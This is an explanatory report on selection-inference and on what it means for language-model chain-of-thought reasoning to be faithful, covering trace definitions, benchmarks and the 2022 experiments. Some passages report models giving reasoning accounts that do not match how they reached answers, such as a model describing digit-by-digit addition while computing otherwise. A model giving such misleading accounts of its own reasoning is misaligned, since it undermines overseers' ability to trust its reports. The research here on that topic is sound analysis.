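# Selection-inference and faithful chain-of-thought reasoning

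## What does it mean for a chain of reasoning to be faithful?

Selection-inference is a method for making a language model reason in small steps, each of which lists the statements it relies on. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) developed it at DeepMind, in *Selection-Inference*, for problems where the model must work out what follows from a short text containing all the relevant facts and rules. The model picks premises from the text in one call, then draws a conclusion in a second call that receives only those premises. The aim is reasoning that a reader can check. Such reasoning is usually called "faithful", but researchers use that word for different properties, and a chain of reasoning can have one of these properties without another.

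### Chains of thought

A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its numerical weights until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well across an enormous collection of writing. The model answers a question by making this prediction repeatedly. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. A prompt can include a few solved examples of the task, which influence the output without changing the weights. In fine-tuning, developers change the weights by training the model further on examples of the task.

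In ordinary prompting by example, each example pairs a question with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, between the two. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The worked answer states that two cans of three make six balls, and that five and six make 11. After a handful of such examples, a large model wrote out intermediate steps for new questions too. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores. Small models gained nothing and produced fluent but illogical chains.

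This procedure does not ensure that the chain follows from the problem. The model produces the steps and the answer in one pass, and each word is a likely continuation of the text so far, given what the model learned in training. A rule that the problem never stated can be a very likely continuation. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) object that the model in such a chain can support an answer with "knowledge" of its own, which may be false. They also object that the model need not use the chain at all, since it still has access to the question when it answers.

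A chain of reasoning can contain wrong steps and still reach the right answer. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) reproduces an example in which a model is asked how many hours of reading Jo has left. Her book has 210 pages, and she is on page 90 after being on page 60 an hour ago. The model correctly finds that 120 pages remain, but then calculates that Jo read 60 − 90 = −30 pages in the past hour. In the next line it drops the minus sign and divides 120 by 30 to get four hours, so a grader who checks only the answer would give it full marks.

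How often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning depends heavily on the problems and on what counts as an error. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which one Google model, LaMDA, had answered GSM8K problems correctly, and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. Much stronger models did not appear to do better on much harder questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions at the edge of what current systems can do. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a genuine reasoning error. Yeadon and colleagues marked the first false statement in a solution whether or not the answer depended on it, so some of the 24 may still contain a sound argument for the answer. The errors were also difficult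 to judge, and the lead author had to settle the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports higher rates for some models, with 12 in 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini compared with 4 in 29 for GPT-5. But its 32 problems are ones on which a baseline model had reached the right answer only through bad derivations, so the results show that the fault persists in strong models but are weak evidence of how common it is.

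### Steps, traces and validity

Creswell and Shanahan give four definitions, modelled on textbook logic, that make it possible to say exactly what is wrong with a chain.

- **Step.** A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩. The selection s is a set of statements, the premises of the step, and the inference i is one statement.
- **Trace.** A reasoning trace is a pair ⟨C, T⟩. The context C is the set of statements given at the outset, and T is a sequence of steps ⟨s₀, i₀⟩, ⟨s₁, i₁⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, iₙ⟩.
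- **Connected.** A trace is connected if and only if, for every step ⟨sₖ, iₖ⟩ and every statement q in sₖ, either q ∈ C or q = iⱼ for some j < k. In words: every premise comes from the context or from the conclusion of an earlier step.
- **Valid.** A trace is valid if it is connected and, in every step, i follows logically from s.

The definitions of step and trace specify only a format, so a worthless argument can satisfy them as well as a good one. Validity is the only requirement that involves logic. A program can check connectedness by comparing strings, without interpreting the sentences, provided the trace repeats its premises word for word.

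A problem from the 2022 selection-inference paper shows the definitions at work. Creswell and colleagues placed it, with its solution, in the prompt for the chain-of-thought system against which they compared their own method. Red people are nice. Nice people are kind. People who are both kind and red are white. Fiona is red. Does it follow that Fiona is not white? The solution takes three steps:

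| Step | Selection | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red people are nice; Fiona is red | Fiona is nice |
| 2 | Nice people are kind; Fiona is nice | Fiona is kind |
| 3 | Kind and red people are white; Fiona is kind; Fiona is red | Fiona is white |

So the answer is no, because the context implies the opposite. Step 2 uses the premise "Fiona is nice", which is not in the context but is the conclusion of step 1. Step 3 likewise takes "Fiona is kind" from an earlier step, so the trace is connected. It is also valid, because each inference follows from its selection.

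Now suppose that a model writes this instead:

| Step | Selection | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red people are nice; Fiona is red | Fiona is nice |
| 2 | Nice people are white; Fiona is nice | Fiona is white |

The answer is the same and still correct, and each inference follows from its selection. But the context contains no rule that nice people are white, and no earlier step concludes one. The rule is an invented premise, often called a hallucinated premise in the literature, and it leaves the trace unconnected and therefore invalid. The invented rule would cause an error if the context said that Ben is nice but not whether he is red. It would imply that he is white, although the real rules don't determine his colour.

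A trace can also fail in the opposite way, by drawing an invalid conclusion from premises it was given. For example, a model might conclude that Fiona is white from "kind and red people are white" and "Fiona is red". Both premises are in the context, so the trace is connected, but the conclusion does not follow because nothing so far has established that Fiona is kind. A safeguard against invented premises would not prevent this error.

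### Faithful to the text, faithful to the process

Everything so far concerns the relation between the written steps and the context. Much of the literature on chain-of-thought instead uses "faithfulness" to mean that the written steps reflect how the model arrived at its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) observes that many researchers confuse the two. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of human-labelled reasoning steps, calls the first context faithfulness and the second process faithfulness, and this report uses those names.

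Pham and colleagues call a step context-faithful if the supplied text supports every claim it introduces, either directly or by valid deduction. Every step of a valid trace is context-faithful, but a trace whose steps are all context-faithful may not be valid, because the definition allows omissions that connectedness does not. For example, "Red people are kind" follows from two of the rules in the Fiona problem, so a step that uses it is context-faithful, but the trace is unconnected unless an earlier step has derived it.

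Process faithfulness can fail while context faithfulness holds. If a stray note in Fiona's prompt gives away the answer, the model might copy it and then write out the valid three-step trace anyway. The context would fully support each step, but none of the steps would have produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table, with a component for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the result, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method correctly gives 95, but the model's description leaves out the lookup.

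A trace can also be faithful to the process but unfaithful to the context. Suppose the model that wrote "nice people are white" did rely on that rule, so that changing the rule in the written trace would change the answer. The trace then accurately records the model's argument, even though the context doesn't support the rule.

Barez and colleagues break process faithfulness down into four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, meaning that replacing a step with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must depend causally on the reasoning. The account must be complete, disclosing every critical influence on the answer. And the reasoning must be sound by the ordinary standards of its field. They write that soundness is not strictly necessary, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call all four requirements jointly necessary. The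 earlier statement is better, because an accurate report of fallacious reasoning has to include the fallacy. Requiring soundness confuses the quality of the reasoning with the accuracy of the report.

Reading a trace can sometimes refute process faithfulness, but it cannot confirm it. Barez and colleagues mention a chain that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later adds it up as 13, the correct value, without comment. Following the written steps would not have produced the model's answer, so something unwritten must have contributed. Jo's vanishing minus sign is a similar case. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses two formal definitions to show why reading cannot confirm faithfulness. One compares the model's chain with the correct chain. The other changes the intermediate step and checks whether the final answer depends on that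 step alone. A chain can match the correct one perfectly and still be an explanation after the fact, which only the second test can detect.

### Truth and plausibility

Neither kind of faithfulness guarantees a true answer. In one test problem from the selection-inference paper, wolves are afraid of mice and Gertrude is a wolf. A valid trace concludes that Gertrude is afraid of mice, which is the right answer to the problem even though the premise about wolves is false. Correct steps also don't guarantee the answer that the context supports. A model could correctly derive that Fiona is nice and kind, stop one step early, and wrongly guess that she is not white. Pham and colleagues found fully context-faithful traces with wrong answers.

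How convincing a trace sounds is separate from whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the first property plausibility and distinguish it from process faithfulness, which they simply call faithfulness. They imagine a system that explains its decisions by highlighting words in its input. It highlights random content words when its decision is correct and random punctuation when its decision is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, but the explanations would contain no information about how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the inner process, because if they knew the process they would not need the explanation.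 They also argue that assessments of faithfulness should not depend on whether the model's answers are correct, because it should be possible to explain a model's mistakes as readily as its successes.

This argument does not apply to context faithfulness, because anyone with the context can check whether it contains a rule about nice people being white, whatever the model did internally. This practical advantage explains much of the appeal of traces that name their premises. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it departs from the model's process. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is on particular tasks.

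By Creswell and Shanahan's own definition, a system reasons faithfully when its underlying computations match the standard definitions of logical validity. Accordingly, one part of their system selects premises, another sees only those premises and draws an inference, and the answer depends on the last inference. Like process faithfulness, this is a claim about how the system reached its answer, but it covers only the connections between calls to the model. The computation within each call is as opaque as in any other language model. Creswell and Shanahan accept that they cannot guarantee the logic of each inference; by their account, the design ensures connectedness, but ensures validity only if the inferences are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against taking such designs on trust. They treat "interpretable by construction" as a claim by the system's makers that needs the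 same tests as any other.

### Three test sets

The experiments on selection-inference use problems from three collections.

bAbI, by Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, consists of twenty kinds of toy question that a program generates, many of them from a simulated world in which characters walk between rooms and carry things about. Creswell and colleagues used five of the twenty: three ask for a location that depends on one, two or three facts, one tests deduction (sheep fear wolves, Gertrude is a sheep), and one tests induction.

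The ProofWriter dataset (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) contains facts and rules in templated English, like those about Fiona, along with statements to judge and their possible proofs, which have up to five steps in the hardest set. In the version that Creswell and colleagues used, a statement is labelled unknown if it can be neither proved nor refuted. They removed these items so that every remaining problem had a proof of the statement or of its negation.

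*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presents EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 trees written by trained annotators. Each tree shows how the answer to a grade-school science question follows from simple facts, in 3.2 steps on average. One version of the task supplies only the facts the tree needs, and a harder version adds 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences.

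The standard for whether a step "follows logically" differs between ProofWriter, EntailmentBank and bAbI. ProofWriter generates its problems from formal logic programs, so a machine can determine whether a step is correct. EntailmentBank's annotators used a looser standard, a conclusion that "a person would typically infer", which leaves validity partly to human judgement. The induction task in bAbI rewards answers that no valid trace could reach. For example, given that Brian is a lion, Brian is white and Greg is a lion, the expected answer for Greg's colour is white, although one lion being white doesn't prove that another is.

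## How does selection-inference build each step from stated premises?

Creswell and colleagues developed selection-inference after testing how well language models with up to 280 billion parameters (adjustable weights) handled logic on 46 tasks. The models did well at drawing one conclusion from a few relevant statements, but worse when a question needed several steps or came with irrelevant material. One set of questions, 2WikiMultiHop, requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. To answer when Michael Baden-Powell's father died, for example, a model has to find out who the father was and then when he died. Given only the questions, the models answered 13.62% correctly on average. Adding whole Wikipedia paragraphs that included the relevant facts lowered the score to 1.47%, while adding only the relevant facts raised it to 35.55%. The models could often use the right facts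 but had trouble picking them out, so selection-inference makes picking them out a separate task.

The survey appears in the version of the paper published in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In a May 2022 preprint, Creswell and colleagues counted 50 tasks and gave slightly different scores for some of the systems they compared. The method is the same in both versions, although the preprint's pseudocode includes a test for when to stop and the ICLR pseudocode only counts steps.

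### The loop

The procedure starts with a context C₀, a question q and a number of steps H, which the experimenter fixes in advance. At each step t, three things happen:

1. **Selection.** The model receives the current context Cₜ and the question q, and picks a set of statements sₜ from Cₜ.
2. **Inference.** The model receives sₜ without the rest of the context and without the question, and writes one new statement iₜ.
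3. **Update.** A program adds the new statement to the context, so that Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {iₜ}.

After H steps, the last inference supplies the answer. (The published pseudocode returns the last selection instead, but this is evidently a slip, as the text describes the final inference as the answer.)

The same model does both selection and inference, and only the prompts differ. Each prompt begins with worked examples, five in the experiments. Each example in the selection prompt contains a context, a question and a good selection. The selection always consists of a statement, the words "We know that", and one or more further statements. Each example in the inference prompt contains only a selection, the word "Therefore" and a conclusion.

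On the Fiona problem, a run without errors would take three steps. In each of them the selection call receives every statement then in the context, along with the question of whether Fiona is not white. The inference call receives much less:

| Step | Statements available for selection | What the inference call receives after its examples | New statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three rules and "Fiona is red" | Red people are nice. We know that Fiona is red. Therefore, | Fiona is nice |
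| 2 | The same four and "Fiona is nice" | Nice people are kind. We know that Fiona is nice. Therefore, | Fiona is kind |
| 3 | The same five and "Fiona is kind" | Kind and red people are white. We know that Fiona is red and Fiona is kind. Therefore, | Fiona is white |

At step 1, the input to the inference call includes neither the rule for being white nor the question about Fiona's colour. At step 2, the input includes "Fiona is nice" in the same form as the original facts, with nothing to mark it as the model's own output. When the loop ends, a program compares the inferences with the statement in the question. None of them matches "Fiona is not white", so the program returns "false", which is correct.

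### Choosing premises from a list

To make a selection, a program uses the model to calculate how probable each statement in the context would be as the next piece of text, then takes the most probable. Creswell and colleagues chose this method because the model often made up facts when they let it write the selection itself.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, called the log-likelihood. For a candidate statement x with tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the score is

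score(x) = Σⱼ log P(xⱼ | p, C, q, s, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where p is the set of worked examples, C the context, q the question and s whatever the selection already contains. The program adds the highest-scoring statement to s and repeats the process until the selection is complete.

Suppose the invented rule "nice people are white" would score −3 in the Fiona problem, while the best real statement scores −5. A model writing freely would be more likely to produce the invented rule, but the scoring procedure returns the real statement because the invented one is not among the candidates. Every premise is therefore copied word for word from the context or an earlier inference, so every trace is connected by construction. The restriction doesn't ensure that the chosen statement is useful, because one candidate has the highest score even if all of them are poor.

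Summing log-probabilities also penalizes long statements, because each extra token lowers the total. Creswell and colleagues tested whether dividing by length helped models choose between the possible answers to a question, and it made little difference (67.92% with the adjustment, 68.3% without). The bias could matter more in selection, because premises vary more in length than answers do, from "Fiona is red" to rules with two conditions.

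Another difficulty was that some ProofWriter rules need one fact and others need two. For these problems, Creswell and colleagues limited each selection to two facts and added "Therefore" to the list of candidates, which the model could choose to end the selection early. In the Fiona example, the model would stop after one fact in steps 1 and 2 and select two facts in step 3.

Picking statements one at a time keeps the number of scorings manageable. Each pick requires a score for every available statement, and the context grows by one statement after each step. If picked statements stay available, as they do in the published algorithm, three steps with two picks each from a context of 20 facts require 2 × (20 + 21 + 22) = 126 scorings, plus three short generated inferences. Scoring every possible pair would require 190 evaluations for the first selection alone, compared with 40.

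An early mistake in choosing premises spoils the whole selection for that step. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which five rules conclude that someone is white and the goal is to show that Anne is. Two of the rules also require the person to be red or blue, and nothing in the context says that Anne is either. If the model starts with "Cold, red people are white", no later pick can turn the selection into a good argument. However, the model can still recover at the next step. One bAbI problem asked for the colour of Greg, a lion. The model first selected facts about a grey swan and inferred that swans are often grey. It then selected facts about a white lion and inferred that lions are often white, which gave the right answer even though the statement about swans was still in the context.

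### Why the inference call does not get the question

The inference call does not receive the question, so the model has little to go on except the selected facts. If it did receive the question, it could answer directly. For example, a model asked what Emily is afraid of and given two irrelevant facts about swans could still guess "mice" and be right some of the time. The swan facts would then appear in the trace as the grounds for an unrelated conclusion. Creswell and colleagues call the traces produced without the question causal, meaning that each step depends on the one before and the answer cannot bypass the selections.

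The inference call has some guidance beyond the selected premises. For bAbI's two-fact location problems, the worked examples end in conclusions such as "the apple is in the bedroom", which show what kind of conclusion the task requires. This helps because most selections permit several valid conclusions, only some of which are useful. What the model learned in training can also influence the conclusion.

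A more important gap is that the selection call does receive the question. It needs the question to tell which facts are relevant, but this means the model could favour an answer and choose premises that lead to it. In one of the paper's examples, Bernhard and Brian are white rhinos, Greg is a green rhino, and the question is the colour of a fourth rhino, Julius. The model selected Greg and concluded that Julius is green. The trace shows that the answer rests on Greg, so a reader can object that two of the three known rhinos are white, but it doesn't show why the model preferred Greg.

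### What it costs

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes all the steps in one pass. Creswell and colleagues argue that selection-inference, properly implemented, can be at least as efficient. A model has to write text one token at a time, but it can score all the tokens of an existing sentence at once. Selection-inference scores more and writes less, so it should be faster if the two methods handle about the same number of tokens.

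The weak point in this argument is the assumption about equal numbers of tokens, which counts only the selected statements even though the model has to score every candidate. In the example with 20 facts, it scores 126 statements to pick six. All the candidates for a pick follow the same prompt, so an implementation can process that prompt once and reuse the result, but the work still grows with the length of the context. Kazemi and colleagues compared selection-inference with their own method, LAMBADA, which works backwards from the statement to be proved. Selection-inference needed 3.8 times as many model calls as LAMBADA on one-step ProofWriter problems and 11.8 times as many on five-step problems.

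### The 2022 experiment

Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten of the tasks from their survey: the five from bAbI and five sets of ProofWriter problems that need zero, one, two, three or five steps. They used a model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Gopher family, which the preprint names and the ICLR version leaves anonymous. They compared it with the same model prompted in two other ways and with a model forty times as large. In the chain-of-thought prompts, they used the same worked examples as for selection-inference, with selection and inference run together. These are the average scores in the ICLR version:

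| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference | 58.75% | not tested |
| Chain-of-thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Direct answer, written by the model | 2.94% | 33.84% |
| Direct answer, chosen from a list | 59.21% | 52.94% |

In the preprint, the large model scores 31.19% when it writes its own answers. When choosing from a list, the small model scores 57.31% and the large one scores 51.45%.

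Selection-inference multiplied the small model's score on written answers by twenty, but the starting score of 2.94% is too low to measure reasoning. Random guessing among the permitted answers would average about 35%, since the location questions have six possible answers, the deduction and induction questions have four, and ProofWriter statements are either true or false. On ProofWriter, where guessing would give 50%, the small model's written answers scored 0.34%. The scores were this low because the first sentence of the model's output had to match the expected answer exactly, apart from capital letters and punctuation, so an answer in the wrong form scored zero even if the model could have worked out the right one.

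Choosing from a list removes this problem, because the experimenter scores each permitted answer under the model and takes the most probable. The small model then reached 59.21%, slightly more than selection-inference, yet the ICLR text describes this result as significantly worse than selection-inference, with a p-value of 0.012. The preprint gives the small model's result as 57.31%, which would put selection-inference ahead, but by only a point and a half. The experiment therefore does not show that selection-inference improves average accuracy over asking the same model to choose an answer.

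Creswell and colleagues point out that selection-inference had to write its answers, which is harder than choosing them. This is a fair objection, but the scoring also helped selection-inference. For bAbI, a program took the last word of the final inference, so "emily is afraid of mice" counted as "mice". For ProofWriter, any statement that matched none of the inferences counted as false. The system therefore got credit on false statements even when it failed to refute them. In the Fiona problem, a run that stopped at "Fiona is kind" would have scored as well as the complete one. The appendix gives a real example from the fine-tuned version of the system. To refute the statement that the lion does not visit the mouse, the model had to show that the lion chases the mouse, is therefore green, and therefore visits the mouse. It derived twice that the lion is green, then ran out of steps. Creswell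 and colleagues present this as a failure, but under their scoring rule the answer "false" would be correct.

The paper's summaries of the gain are hard to reconcile with its results. According to the introduction, selection-inference almost triples the score of the same model used directly and almost doubles its chain-of-thought score. In the results, its average score is twenty times that of the direct model when that model writes its answers, no higher when that model chooses them, and 1.4 times the chain-of-thought average.

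The comparison with chain-of-thought is more informative, since both methods had to write their answers and had seen the same examples. Selection-inference led by 17 points and also beat the much larger model using chain-of-thought. The lead seems to come from ProofWriter, where the small model scored 57.93% with selection-inference and 15.73% with chain-of-thought. If all ten tasks count equally, that 42-point gap on the ProofWriter half more than accounts for the overall lead, and chain-of-thought must have done better on the other half. This is a rough inference, as one caption mentions eleven datasets. The selection-inference score is only eight points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the chain-of-thought score is again well below it, so part of the gap probably reflects the form of the answers too.

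In an independent test with a stronger model, chain-of-thought outperformed selection-inference. Kazemi and colleagues, at Google Research, ran both on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and compared them with their own method, LAMBADA. On five-step ProofWriter problems, including those with the answer "unknown", LAMBADA scored 44% higher than chain-of-thought and 56% higher than selection-inference, in relative terms. On five-step problems from PrOntoQA, another collection of artificial logic puzzles, it scored 37% and 113% higher. Chain-of-thought must therefore have scored about 1.1 times as high as selection-inference on ProofWriter and about 1.6 times as high on PrOntoQA. Kazemi and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned selection-inference as carefully as its inventors would, but they also identified specific weaknesses. On five-step ProofWriter problems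 where a proof existed and selection-inference missed it, the five inferences were all different in only 29% of cases and all the same in 7%. On PrOntoQA, selection-inference had a strong tendency to answer "disproved".

All these scores come from 2022 models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 84% on a set of short formal proofs under strict marking, while the older GPT-4o scored 4%. The tasks differ from those used with Gopher, so the scores can't be compared directly. But the gap between generations is so large that a 17-point lead on a 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to what selection-inference would add today. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) still presents the method as a way to get more reasoning out of a model without retraining it.

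### The quality of the traces

The method was meant to improve more than accuracy. Two of the paper's authors read the traces for 50 random problems from each bAbI task and judged whether the selected facts were in the context, whether the selection was logically valid, and whether the inference followed from it. Each cell in the table gives the result for chain-of-thought, then for selection-inference.

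| bAbI task | Facts in the context | Valid selection | Correct inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, one fact | 82% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 52% / 96% |
| Location, two facts | 68% / 100% | 12% / 24% | 16% / 24% |
| Location, three facts | 6% / 100% | 4% / 12% | 2% / 2% |
| Deduction | 62% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 68% / 100% |
| Induction | 42% / 100% | 52% / 62% | 52% / 58% |

The authors rated their own system, and the wording of the traces may have revealed which system produced them. The column for facts in the context doesn't need the same caution, because anyone can check it by comparing sentences. Selection-inference scores 100% there by design, while chain-of-thought averaged 52%, so it often used facts from outside the context. But on the location problems with three facts, only 12% of selection-inference's selections were valid, even though every fact came from the context.

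Kazemi and colleagues found a similar weakness in chain-of-thought with the larger PaLM model. They hand-checked PaLM's proofs for 50 five-step ProofWriter problems that it had answered correctly. Only 28% of the proofs were right, and 48% contained invented facts or rules. They suspect that the model exploited regularities in the dataset, for example that statements containing "not" are mostly false. Such shortcuts may also have helped the Gopher model when it chose answers from a list. Comparing answers alone can therefore understate what selection-inference contributes, and the evidence for the method is stronger for its reasoning traces than for its accuracy.

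The bAbI results also provide little evidence about repeated reasoning. Creswell and colleagues ran the loop only once for these tasks, apart from a two-step version of the induction task, so the results mainly show the effect of splitting a single step into selection and inference. Repetition matters on the deeper ProofWriter problems, where selection-inference's advantage over the other methods shrank as the number of steps grew.

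### Fine-tuning

Creswell and colleagues blame most failures on selection, and they used fine-tuning to examine this. They trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model to select and another to infer, using single steps from ProofWriter's proofs. The selection model wrote sentence labels, such as "sent 2. We know that sent 4", instead of scoring every statement, and a program replaced the labels with the sentences. This is faster than scoring and still prevents the model from inventing a premise, because it can only refer to sentences that exist.

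The inferring model exceeded 99% accuracy after 300 updates of 16 examples each. The selecting model trained for 40,000 updates, which took 50 hours, and reached more than 80% at most depths. It did worst on the early steps of long problems, where it had to choose a premise that would be useful several steps later. These results support the diagnosis that the model could easily draw a conclusion from the right two or three sentences but had difficulty finding them.

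Using both fine-tuned models raised the ProofWriter score from 57.93% to 78.95%. The other prompted methods had no such training, so a fairer comparison is with the same 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write a whole proof in one go. To compare the traces, Creswell and colleagues divided the number of steps shared by the model's proof and the correct one by the number of distinct steps across both proofs. A proof with all three correct steps and one superfluous step would score 3/4. Selection-inference scored significantly higher than the model that wrote whole proofs, which found most of the necessary steps but often put them in the wrong order, repeated some and added unnecessary ones.

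### The limits that its makers admit

Creswell and colleagues call the system a proof of concept, and its most obvious gap is that it has no way to determine when to stop. In the ProofWriter experiments, the experimenters ran each problem for the number of steps it needed, which a user would not know. Running more steps raised the chance of reaching the answer, especially on one-step problems, but the system often repeated its last step after it had finished.

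The method also requires a supplied context that contains all the necessary facts and rules, and a question that has a definite answer. Creswell and colleagues leave it to future work to retrieve the facts and rules from a larger collection and to handle ambiguous or unanswerable questions.

Selection-inference doesn't check an inference before adding it to the context. If the model concludes at step 1 that Fiona is unkind, that statement joins the original facts, and the selection call at step 2 can pick it like any other. Creswell and colleagues suggest adding a verifier to keep false inferences out, and note that a person reading the trace could replace a wrong statement and rerun the steps after it.

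## Does the fine-tuned system prevent invented premises?

In August 2022, three months after the selection-inference preprint, Creswell and Shanahan published a version that could decide when to stop and could compare several lines of reasoning and choose one. It almost never used a premise from outside the context, but it sometimes gave correct answers that could not be validly derived from the context.

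### Selecting by label

The system consists of four language models, each fine-tuned from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. One selects premises and one draws inferences. A third, the halter, checks whether the reasoning has reached an answer. The fourth, the value function, scores unfinished traces. Creswell and Shanahan trained each model separately. They never trained the whole system to get final answers right, which would have rewarded any shortcut that led to a correct answer.

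As in the earlier fine-tuning experiment, the selection model takes the question and the context as input and outputs sentence labels. A program replaces each label with the sentence it refers to, and the inference model receives only the resulting text.

Both models learned from single steps of the correct proofs, this time from EntailmentBank as well as ProofWriter. Given correct selections from ProofWriter, the inference model produced the expected conclusion at least 99.9% of the time. EntailmentBank is harder to mark because the same conclusion can take many forms. There, 64% of the inferences passed a threshold on an automatic measure of similarity to the expected conclusion.

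These figures don't show what the model does when nothing follows from a selection. It was trained only on selections that supported a conclusion. On ProofWriter, it could get a perfect score by copying the conclusion of the selected rule and filling in a name, without checking whether the rule's conditions were met. Several traces in the paper's appendix suggest that it sometimes did this.

### Knowing when to stop

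After each new inference, the halter receives the inference and the question, with a prompt asking whether it knows the answer. One EntailmentBank question asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and the context explains that runways are pathways for airplanes and that more pathways usually mean less congestion. The system first infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. The halter outputs "No", so the loop continues. The system then infers that congestion usually decreases as the number of runways increases, and the halter outputs "Yes". A further call gives the same model the inference and the four possible answers, but not the question, and asks which answer matches the inference most closely. The model picks the one about increasing the number of runways.

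Creswell and Shanahan left the question out of the matching call so that the model would have to use the inference instead of its own knowledge. If the halter does not output "Yes" within a set number of steps, the system returns "Unknown".

They used a simpler halter for ProofWriter. It receives the inference and the question together and outputs "True", "False" or "Unknown" in one call. They considered this safe because the dataset pairs every statement with its negation, so they expected a model that saw only the question to be right half the time.

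One version of Tafjord and colleagues' ProofWriter model needed no halter. It derived every conclusion it could, then looked among them for the statement being tested or its negation. This works when there is a definite statement to prove or refute, but not for a question like the one about the airport.

The halter was nearly perfect on ProofWriter when given correct proofs, but chose the right answer on only 88.8% of EntailmentBank questions. In one failure, it was given the inference that heat causes an ice cube to melt, and it chose the option that the ice cube's melting point decreases instead of the correct one, that the ice cubes gain energy. The halter was not shown the question, so it had to rely mostly on how closely each option resembled the inference.

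The matching call can also add information that the inference lacks. One question was what type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator, with four options that combined moist or dry with warm or cool. The last inference was only that the air mass would be warm, which fits both "dry and warm" and "moist and warm". The halter correctly chose "moist and warm". The context did mention humidity, but the matching call did not include the context, so the model either guessed or relied on what it had learned in training.

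The option to return "Unknown" was useful. On the problems the system did answer, its accuracy was nearly perfect on ProofWriter, 87.5% on EntailmentBank questions with only the relevant facts, and 83.7% on those with irrelevant facts added.

Recent models still have trouble recognizing when they lack the information to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that training models to reason at length made them better at answering but worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a wider gap between answering and abstaining in reasoning models than in versions of the same models without that training. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), the experimenters removed one necessary example from linguistic puzzles and told models to abstain if the context was insufficient. Of 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 declined two,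 Gemini six and Claude thirty. Claude's abstentions did not correspond to how much the deletion had damaged the puzzle. These results show that the problem a separate halter addresses remains, but not that a halter would do better, because the tasks are much more varied than ProofWriter.

### Scoring unfinished traces

The selection model can choose different statements each time it runs, so one problem can lead to many traces. The value function helps the system choose among them. It takes the context, the question and the steps so far, and scores those steps by the log probability it assigns to the word "correct" as a description of them.

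Creswell and Shanahan define a correct step as one that is both logically valid and part of the shortest reference proof. The reference proofs supply the positive examples for training. The negative examples come from damaging them, as in this problem about a bald eagle:

1. **Take a correct trace.** Nice people are cold and the eagle is nice, so the eagle is cold. The next step would combine this with the rule that nice, cold people are rough and conclude that the eagle is rough.
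2. **Replace a premise.** A program swaps one of the supporting statements for a random statement from the context. Here the selection ends up containing a second rule, that anyone who is nice and not cold is not round, in place of the fact that the eagle is cold.
3. **Draw the inference.** The inference model receives the altered selection and concludes that the eagle is not round.
4. **Label the result.** The altered trace becomes an example of "incorrect" reasoning.

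This method produces negative examples without human annotators, but "incorrect" covers two faults. The eagle's step is invalid because the second rule applies only to someone who is not cold. In an example about coal, the altered step concludes that producing electricity from coal usually requires burning it. This follows from the selected statements but doesn't lead to the answer, which is about pollution. A low score can therefore mean either that a step is invalid or that it is unhelpful.

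The system uses the scores in a beam search, which keeps several traces going at once. If it generates three candidate steps at a time and keeps two traces, it starts with three one-step traces and discards the worst. It then generates three continuations for each of the remaining two and keeps the best two of the resulting six. This continues until the halter has stopped every remaining trace.

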